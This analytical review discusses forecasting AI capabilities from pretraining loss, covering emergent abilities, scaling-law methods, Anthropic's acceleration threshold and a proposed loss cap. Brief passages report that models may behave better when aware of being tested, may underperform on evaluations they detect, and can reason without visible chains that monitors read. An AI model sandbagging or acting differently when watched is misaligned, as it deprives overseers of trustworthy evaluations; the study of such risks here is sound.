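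Most of this was voluntary, so the companies chose what to measure and how to describe it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls such releases "patchy". An episode from August shows how much the description can matter. In its public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

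A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

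An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest earlier one, so if March 2024 to October 2025 was a slow period for Anthropic, METR's doubling would not meet the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason has some force even for people who distrust the first, because anyone worried about the pace of AI should not want every company to adopt the fastest methods. That reason justifies withholding a training method better than it justifies withholding a measured rate of progress, and Anthropic did let METR publish its overall conclusions.

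### Estimates that rest on staff judgment

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped them up. Their average estimate in October was about 12-fold. METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

In May, METR (2026) criticised a more formal survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the results provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

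Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them can also be misleading. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that AI changes which work a company does. A researcher who can now set up an experiment in one hour instead of eight might report being eight times faster. Without AI, though, the researcher might have skipped that experiment and spent the day on a more promising one, so the company gains less than that figure suggests.

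Cotra is surprised by how closely the 12-fold figure matches the estimate that labour must have become about ten times more productive. The match is weaker support than it looks, because almost any answer from the staff would have seemed to fit. METR would not have been surprised by either a 1.3-fold or a threefold speed-up. If training compute and better methods each drove half of the earlier progress, the first requires only 2.6 times as much labour and the second requires 25 times as much.

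## Does a predictable loss tell which abilities will appear, and when?

The four views differ first on how much a loss forecast shows about a model's abilities. With a good scaling law, a developer can estimate a planned model's loss before training it. People who trust the trends think this estimate also indicates roughly what the model will be able to do. Their critics think it indicates very little about any particular ability. This dispute concerns progress hidden inside the network, because even a company that could see all its own scores would still have to work out what a predicted loss implies about abilities.

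### Predictable loss and surprising skills

The argument goes back to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which pointed out that large language models combine very predictable loss with unpredictable abilities. One of its examples was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, so testing only those would have shown almost no improvement with size. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

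Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's abilities to predicting the weather, which is harder for a given day than for a whole season. One task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss hardly moves. They also warn that predictable loss makes a larger model a safer investment, so companies build it before anyone knows what it will be able to do.

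Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The table gives the smallest scale at which some of these abilities appeared.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
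|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The largest GPT-3 model had done no better than chance on the last of these, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and without the architectural change they had suggested.

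These thresholds depend on how researchers bring out the ability. A LaMDA model with only 40 million parameters got better at eight-digit addition when researchers trained it to write out its working. Its training used about 260 times less compute than that of the GPT-3 model that first managed three-digit addition from a few examples in its prompt. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but an ability can evidently be much closer than it appears.

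### The reply that harsh metrics create the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every token is correct. If errors are independent, then

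accuracy = p^L

The table shows this for an answer of ten tokens.

| Accuracy per token (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Wrong tokens out of ten | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The first three columns improve steadily. The score in the last column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't really independent, but they found much the same pattern in real models.

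"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size.

Small tests make the problem worse. A model that solves one sum in a thousand has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums, so it looks incapable. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

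They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. This figure alone is weak evidence that the metrics created the jumps, because two very common metrics would account for most of them anyway. A better test was to score the same tasks with a different metric. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve suddenly, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

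### What a gentler metric leaves open

Between the first and third rows of the table, the model goes from five wrong tokens to two. A metric that gives partial credit would show this progress, but the model still gets at least one token wrong in nine answers out of ten. If the ten tokens are a password or a line of code, an answer with two mistakes is useless, so the relevant metric is the one that requires every token to be right. It can therefore be true both that the ability appeared suddenly and that the model improved gradually.

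It is also hard to predict from a smooth measure when an ability will appear. Errors compound over a long task, so if a model's true reliability is 99% per step, a forecaster who expects 98% would predict a success rate of about 13% on a 100-step task instead of 37%. The forecaster also has to know how many steps the task takes and whether the model can notice and fix its mistakes.

Before the reply came out, Wei and colleagues had found that the loss on the correct answers improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the usual scores were still close to chance. They could not use this early sign to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also thought that harsh scoring was at best part of the explanation, because abilities had emerged on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer.

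Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that other scientists thought the work of Schaeffer and colleagues did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One reason for doubt is that continuous measures sometimes jump too. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several of them, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together. Loss also stayed flat and then fell steeply in most of the algorithmic tasks with quiet features. These results show that changing the metric doesn't always remove the jump, but the networks were too small to show how often a jump would remain in a frontier model.

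### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A multiple-choice question has only one step, so one might expect scores to follow the loss closely. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the reason they don't. They took five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and followed each question through the calculation that turns a model's predictions into a score:

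1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide it by the combined probability of all the listed options, to get the correct option's share.
4. Mark the question as correct if that share is the largest.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the log-probability in step 1 had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Step 2 did not change this share, because it keeps the models in the same order. Step 3 reduced it to about 40%, and step 4 reduced it further.

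Step 3 does the damage because it brings in the wrong options. The table shows an invented question with four options.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two combined | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | Right |
| Medium | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 38% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 59% | Right |

The probability of the correct option rises tenfold, but the answer goes from right to wrong and back to right. The medium model might have learned that the answer is a gas but not which gas, which would make both oxygen and nitrogen more likely. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too. In real models, these probabilities usually rise with that of the correct option, but they can differ by several orders of magnitude among questions where the correct option is equally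 likely.

These errors don't cancel out over many questions, because only the top option counts. The Brier score helps little, since it also depends on the wrong options. That is a problem for the 2023 argument, which has the same lead author and proposed the Brier score as a remedy. A less strict metric may remove a jump without making the score predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option, but nobody knows yet whether such trends can be extrapolated.

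### Better ways to forecast a score

Forecasters usually predict a test score in two stages. They first predict the loss, or the log-probability of the correct answers, from the planned compute. They then use a curve, often S-shaped, to convert that prediction into accuracy. Meta used this approach for Llama 3. The second stage adds its own error to any carried over from the first.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from training compute C:

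−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For example, a score of 40% on a four-option test gives Q = 0.2. With an illustrative α of 0.3, ten times the compute would raise the score to 58%, and a hundred times to 75%.

They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller training runs, and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The formula's average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 for the two-stage methods. However, they fitted it only to runs that already scored at least five points above chance, so it can predict how fast an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will first appear.

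Which abilities improve predictably also depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on general web text, scores on general knowledge still rose predictably, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A fit made on one mixture of data is therefore of little use for predicting the scores of a model trained on another.

The remaining methods try to get a signal from models that can't do the task yet. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each next token. A model that can't find the crucial step of a proof by itself may still assign that step a high probability after reading the preceding lines. They combine measures such as how highly the model ranks the expert's next token, and give more weight to certain tokens,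 for example rare ones or those where the model's prediction is uncertain.

Their best combination ranked 18 models on hard reasoning tests with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. The correlation for loss on general web text was only 0.36. They also used checkpoints from roughly the first eighteenth of a 7-billion-parameter model's training run to predict its final scores on ten multiple-choice tests. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss. But the new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, and the hard reasoning tests were not among them.

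Another option is to make weaker models better at the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned today's models, training them further on examples of the task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than before, and how much weaker depended on the amount of data.

Suppose an ability appears in a model with 1 billion parameters after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, in one with 3 billion after 1,000 examples, and in one with 10 billion after 100. Extending the trend to ten examples, few enough to fit in a prompt, suggests that a model with about 30 billion parameters would show the ability without any fine-tuning. This forecast could be wrong because fine-tuning can teach a new skill as well as bring out one the model nearly has. It holds only if the amount of fine-tuning needed shrinks regularly as models grow. Even if it doesn't,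 the experiment shows which abilities someone could add to an existing model with a modest amount of data.

### Forecasts from hints

The most impressive results so far come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make a test easier by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. They can also let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. With enough help, even very weak models score above zero.

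Giving a model more of the solution as a hint has much the same effect as training it with more compute, which makes forecasting possible. Suppose a model trained with 10^19 operations needs the whole solution to get half the problems right, one trained with 10^20 needs three quarters of it, and one trained with 10^21 needs half. Each tenfold increase in compute replaces a quarter of the solution, so a model trained with 10^23 operations should get half the problems right without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues make this kind of forecast with a single S-shaped curve, adding hints and compute together as its input.

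The method was tested on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a family of models trained on the same recipe. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, which almost never solved a problem unaided, it predicted the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within three percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

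Standard forecasts can be much worse than that. In another family, the standard forecast from the two smallest models was that the largest would solve almost every problem on a hard maths competition, but it solved only 12%. The forecast from hints was off by three percentage points. Across all the families and tests in the main comparison, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The table compares the methods, but the errors come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

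| Method | What it needs | How far ahead | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, through the loss | Models that already score above chance | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 4.4–4.7 points |
| Direct fit (Krajewski and colleagues) | Models at least five points above chance | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 points |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | Experts' solutions | About 18 times the training | 2.4 points |
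| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Worked solutions, and for the longest forecast a stronger model | 1,000 times the compute | Under 3 points (one forecast) |

The forecast over a factor of 1,000 relied on a stronger model that could see the solution. For an ability that no model has yet, there might not be a model strong enough to help. The forecast also depended on careful measurement. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one training run per model size instead of several, the average error of such forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Fixing this takes fairly little compute, since the extra runs are small.

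More seriously, the main comparison leaves out families in which every model scored zero, because van Adrichem and colleagues considered those forecasts trivial. These cases matter to a safety team, because without them the comparison cannot show how often the method raises false alarms.

The largest model in the GSM8K test was also trained with only about a third of the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020. Every method in the table requires someone to have already named the ability and written a test for it, so Pachocki could not have used any of them to learn which capabilities to expect at a loss of 0.70.

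### How often the fits hold

Most of these results come from researchers who were testing their own methods. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) separately re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found orderly trends. On 18 of them (39%), accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, accuracy fell as models got larger, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, followed a trend too noisy to use, or showed no trend.

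Some trends changed with the details of the experiment. On the CommonsenseQA test, one group's models got better and then worse as their loss fell, while another group's improved steadily, although both groups had used some of the same training data. The groups had set up the test differently, for example with different numbers of answer options. Which of two training datasets looked better also depended on whether Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text or computer code.

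The 39% figure describes a particular set of fairly small models and one family of simple curves, so it is not the chance that a forecast for a frontier model will be right. Some of the failures may also come from too little data. The BoolQ benchmark, for example, showed no trend in one set of models but a clearer one in another set that covered a wider range of losses. Even so, the figure means we can't assume that a task will scale smoothly because others have. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and left out the region near chance, so their results don't contradict this.

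The earlier study found clearer trends when it averaged over dozens of tasks, which supports forecasters who prefer combined scores. But an average over 46 tasks can rise as predicted while performance on the one task that worries people stays flat for years and then jumps.

In October 2026 the same lead author published a more optimistic paper about loss, *Small-Scale Experiments*. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws for loss hold even in models with 4 million parameters if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of settings per model size, but no usable one with four or 16. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss to much larger models.

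They also build on a finding by other researchers that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. This probably explains why loss was such a poor guide to the ranking of the 18 models of Patel and colleagues, which came from six families with different training data and post-training. Within one company's recipe, then, loss may largely determine what a pretrained model can do. But the company still has to find out which abilities go with which loss, and Lourie and colleagues note that this can be hard to know in advance. For some tasks, Du and colleagues found, scores start to follow the loss only after it drops below a threshold, and a forecaster learns where that threshold is once a model has crossed it.

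### How many jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, work out mathematically how a smooth loss curve could be the sum of many jumps. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, which it either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

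If the network needs the k-th most common piece on a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then once it has learned the first n pieces, its remaining loss above the floor is proportional to 1/n^α, a power law like the ones in the Chinchilla formula. With α = 0.4, if a network knows ten times as many pieces, its loss above the floor is about 2.5 times lower. The curve looks smooth because each new piece is rarer than the last, so learning it lowers the average loss by less.

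Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 versions of sparse parity, the task with a few relevant inputs among many. Each version had its own three relevant inputs, and some versions appeared much more often than others. The loss on each version stayed flat for a while and then dropped, but the average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law.

The most common version made up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth most common only about 0.05%, so a sudden improvement on that one hardly changed the average.

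In Pythia, a family of real language models, Michaud and colleagues found some tokens on which the loss dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. If their theory is right, predicting most tokens takes several pieces of knowledge, which the models acquire at different times. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a related theory in which networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel. Gradual learning would give forecasters more time to notice a skill as it forms.

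In the simple version of the theory, both sides of the dispute are right. The loss is predictable because it averages over a huge number of skills, even though each skill appears suddenly because the network either has it or doesn't. If we knew a skill's place in the queue, we could also predict when it would appear. With α = 0.4, a skill ten times further down the queue takes about 25 times as much training data.

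For most abilities that people worry about, such as breaking into a computer network, nobody knows their place in this order. An ability's place depends on how often it helps predict the training text, so a company can make it appear earlier by adding more text where it helps. Abilities that come from post-training may not follow this order. Even if the final loss matched the scaling law's prediction exactly, the company would still have to test the model to find out whether it had the ability.

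## How much ability is added after pretraining, at the same loss?

Loss describes a pretrained model, before post-training turns it into the one a company releases. Forecasters could still use loss to predict the released model's ability if post-training always added about the same amount of ability. But if that amount varies, a forecaster can know the loss exactly and still be badly wrong about what the released model can do.

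This progress can be hidden in either sense. A pretrained network may have an ability that doesn't appear in any score until post-training brings it out. A company may also improve its post-training without outsiders noticing, if they see only its loss curve.

Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss perform alike, but they compared pretrained models that had the same training data, tokenizer and architecture. Companies can change all three between generations, and they then post-train the new models.

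### Kaplan's reply to OpenAI

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan answered Pachocki's call for common limits on loss. He conceded that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he would keep it as an early warning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also considers loss a much better guide to capability than training compute, because training methods have improved so quickly. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That number is the threshold for a frontier model under California and New York law.

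Pachocki had claimed other advantages for loss: it sums up many abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can greatly increase ability with almost no change in loss. The evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's own loss figures with the same models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. 机器之心 and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) both report the figures for the first four models in the table, and 机器之心 adds the last.

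| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have such similar losses that they may well share a pretrained model, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The gain reaches 22 points with o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

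A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most. The table also provides some support for using loss to compare models with similar training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 received the long reasoning training that o1 and o3 did, and of those two, the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher.

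The table doesn't show a consistent relationship between loss and points gained. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with no change in loss, and 27 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra while loss fell by 0.141. Similarly, METR's analysis of the loss data, as reported by 机器之心, found that the fall in OpenAI's loss has sped up far more in 2026 than the rise in the Epoch index.

Kaplan also expects loss to become a worse measure once limits are set on it, because a developer could then raise its measured loss without harming the finished model. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. This would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. A company could lower its score on a combined index only by selling a worse product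 or misreporting the results. High loss also proves little about a model's ability. Ivanov's forum post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

The remaining drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning. They could also move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage. Any forecast of ability based on its old relationship with loss would then be too low.

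Kaplan also thinks this route could be less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to misbehave. In an automated audit where lower scores are better, four Claude models that went through post-training together scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for misalignment, improving as the pretrained model got larger. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the best scorer, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware of being tested. Lowering the loss carries a risk too. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

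### Anthropic's own curve

Kaplan's reply included losses for Anthropic's models, starting with Claude 1 at 0.313 in March 2023. The table gives some of the later losses, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Claude model | Date | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
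| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models show the same pattern as GPT-4o and o1, gaining 10.5 points in eight months at the same loss. Most of that gain came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. The gaps in 2026 are smaller. Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than the unreleased August model despite a higher loss, and Fable 5.2 beats that model by 3.6 points at nearly the same loss. Differences of two or three points could be noise, though.

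Over longer periods, the score does rise as loss falls. Between 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.042 and the score rose by 39 points. Loss is therefore a fair guide to the progress of Anthropic's models over two years, but a poor guide to the difference between two models released a few months apart.

The curve also shows how much outsiders miss when they see only public models. From June to November, loss fell by 0.013 among public models, but by 0.025 when the latest unreleased model is included.

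Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, as Kaplan notes. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, yet they are only three points apart on AECI. The AECI comparison slightly favours Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

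AECI scores shouldn't be mixed with Epoch's public scores either. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group, explains that AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link these benchmarks to the public data, so the two scales can diverge.

### An estimate from open-weight models

Kaplan's examples show that ability can grow at a fixed loss, but they are hand-picked. In late November, Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how fast ability grows on average. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so researchers can measure the loss of all of them on the same text.

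The sample consists of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

index score = c − a × log-perplexity + b × release date

The score is the finished model's result on Epoch's public index, and a, b and c are constants. The constant b is the yearly gain among models whose pretrained versions predict text equally well. Its estimated value is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so gains at fixed perplexity amount to 52% of the trend, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

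The formula fits the scores well (R² = 0.90). Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice of text made little difference. This partly answers a criticism by Toby Ord, who pointed out that OpenAI measures loss on code and that recent models train more heavily on code.

If the estimate carries over to frontier models, a cap on loss would roughly halve the pace of progress rather than stop it. Over two years at the open-weight trend, the best models would gain about 27 points without a cap and about 14 with one (9 to 20, given the interval). Ivanov points out that halving the pace may still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

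Some of the 52% may not come from post-training. If one company pretrains on more mathematics than another, its model can be easier to turn into a good reasoner at the same perplexity, and the formula counts that advantage as an effect of release date. Errors in measuring perplexity would also shift some of its effect onto release date, because later models tend to have lower perplexity. With 19 models, the effects of perplexity and release date are hard to separate cleanly.

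Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially under a cap, when post-training and longer reasoning would be the only ways left to improve them. Companies would then put more money and talent into both, which could push the figure well above 52%. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-off jump from ordinary models to reasoning ones. That jump accounts for most of the 22 points OpenAI gained between GPT-4o and o3, in about a year. Another jump of that size would make a cap far less effective than Ivanov's estimate suggests.

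There is also reason to expect a lower figure, because developers of open-weight models can train them on the outputs of stronger closed models and so gain ability that came from someone else's pretraining. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, and if everyone were under the cap, nobody else would have one either.

### How high post-training can take a given training budget

A forecaster may know a model's pretraining compute but not its loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can score after good post-training. It uses about 5,000 existing evaluations of open-weight models and about 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks.

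Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, the score that only one model in fifty exceeds, and they call the resulting curve a capability boundary. They did not use the average because many of the models had been post-trained badly, and they did not use the single best score because it could be a fluke. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score equally far below it, which pushes the curve upward until about 2% of the models remain above it. An S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute described the boundary about as well as more flexible curves.

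To see whether the boundary moved over time, they divided the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked each curve against the models from the next period. If far more than 2% of the newer models scored above the old curve, the boundary had risen. The table gives the boundary for a training budget of 10^24 operations, about 1.7 times the number used to train Chinchilla.

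| Benchmark | Mainly tests | Boundary at 10^24 operations | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Rose a little early on |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Rose |

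Models released as late as March 2026 also mostly stayed below the old boundaries, except in mathematics. So on four of the six tests, several years of better methods hardly raised the best score achievable with a given amount of compute.

This is encouraging for forecasting from compute, but "stable" is a fairly loose standard here. The share of newer models above a stable boundary was within two points of the intended 2%, so it could have doubled to 4%. The scoring may also explain part of the result. The leaderboard behind the data scores the four stable tests from the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, without letting it write out its reasoning, so post-training that teaches a model to reason at length has little chance to help. The two boundaries that moved were for IFEval and MATH, where the model writes its own answer.

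The mathematics boundary rose mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute. In the same study, the attainable MATH score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the whole period. Both results can hold because small models can also use a lot of pretraining compute. Training 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, twice as many as Chinchilla took, although Chinchilla has more than five times the parameters. Newer small models are often trained on far more text than older ones were, so the rise in the MATH score reflects better pretraining as well as better post-training. On MMLU-Pro, the attainable score for the same size rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their advantage.

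### Bringing out an ability or creating one

When a model gains ability at the same loss, post-training may have elicited something the pretrained model could already do or created something new. A company could find a latent ability by examining the pretrained model before reinforcement learning starts, but warning of a new ability has to come from checkpoints made during post-training.

Repeated attempts are one way to tell whether post-training added an ability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in 100 tries, and 60 times in 100 after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model would have had a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 tries, so the ability was there but unreliable. If the pretrained model fails in a million tries and the finished one succeeds regularly, post-training has probably added something. This method doesn't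 work on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses will also be right eventually.

Reinforcement learning rewards successful outputs, so it has nothing to reward in a model that never succeeds. This gives some reason to expect it to elicit abilities a model already has rather than add new ones. Zhang and colleagues cite recent studies emphasising that post-training often elicits latent abilities, and some of their own results fit this. On MMLU-Pro, pretrained models already score close to the post-training boundary, so post-training seems to add little knowledge. Pretrained models with more compute also sometimes score lower than those with less, whereas the post-training boundary rises much more consistently, so raw pretrained scores seem to understate what some models can be made to do.

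Mathematics fits this pattern less well, because pretrained models score far below the boundary and the boundary kept rising. Either post-training was creating mathematical ability, or companies were getting better at bringing out ability that earlier methods had missed. We can't tell which from the scores alone, or from the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

For long tasks, there may be no clear distinction between adding a new ability and making an existing one more reliable. Because errors compound, post-training that raises a model's reliability per step from 80% to 98% raises its success rate on a 20-step task from about 1% to 67%. The model could already do every step, so in one sense post-training added no new ability, but nobody could have relied on the model to do the whole task before.

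A developer can roughly estimate which abilities a pretrained model already has by fine-tuning it on a small number of examples and seeing which abilities appear. If an ability doesn't appear, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, because a better method might still bring it out, and models that detect that they are being tested may perform below their ability.

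## Do internal changes come before abilities in language models too?

In small networks trained on tasks such as sparse parity and modular addition, parts of a mechanism often form before the score improves. Models trained on text might behave differently, because partial skills help predict text. Researchers have examined quite a few small and medium-sized language models during training and often found internal changes that the scores miss. They have much less often found a change that comes before an ability and doesn't also occur when the ability never develops.

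### Induction heads

Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two heads in different layers that together continue repeated patterns. A previous-token head records, at each token's position, which token came before it. An induction head in a later layer uses this information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to output that token again.

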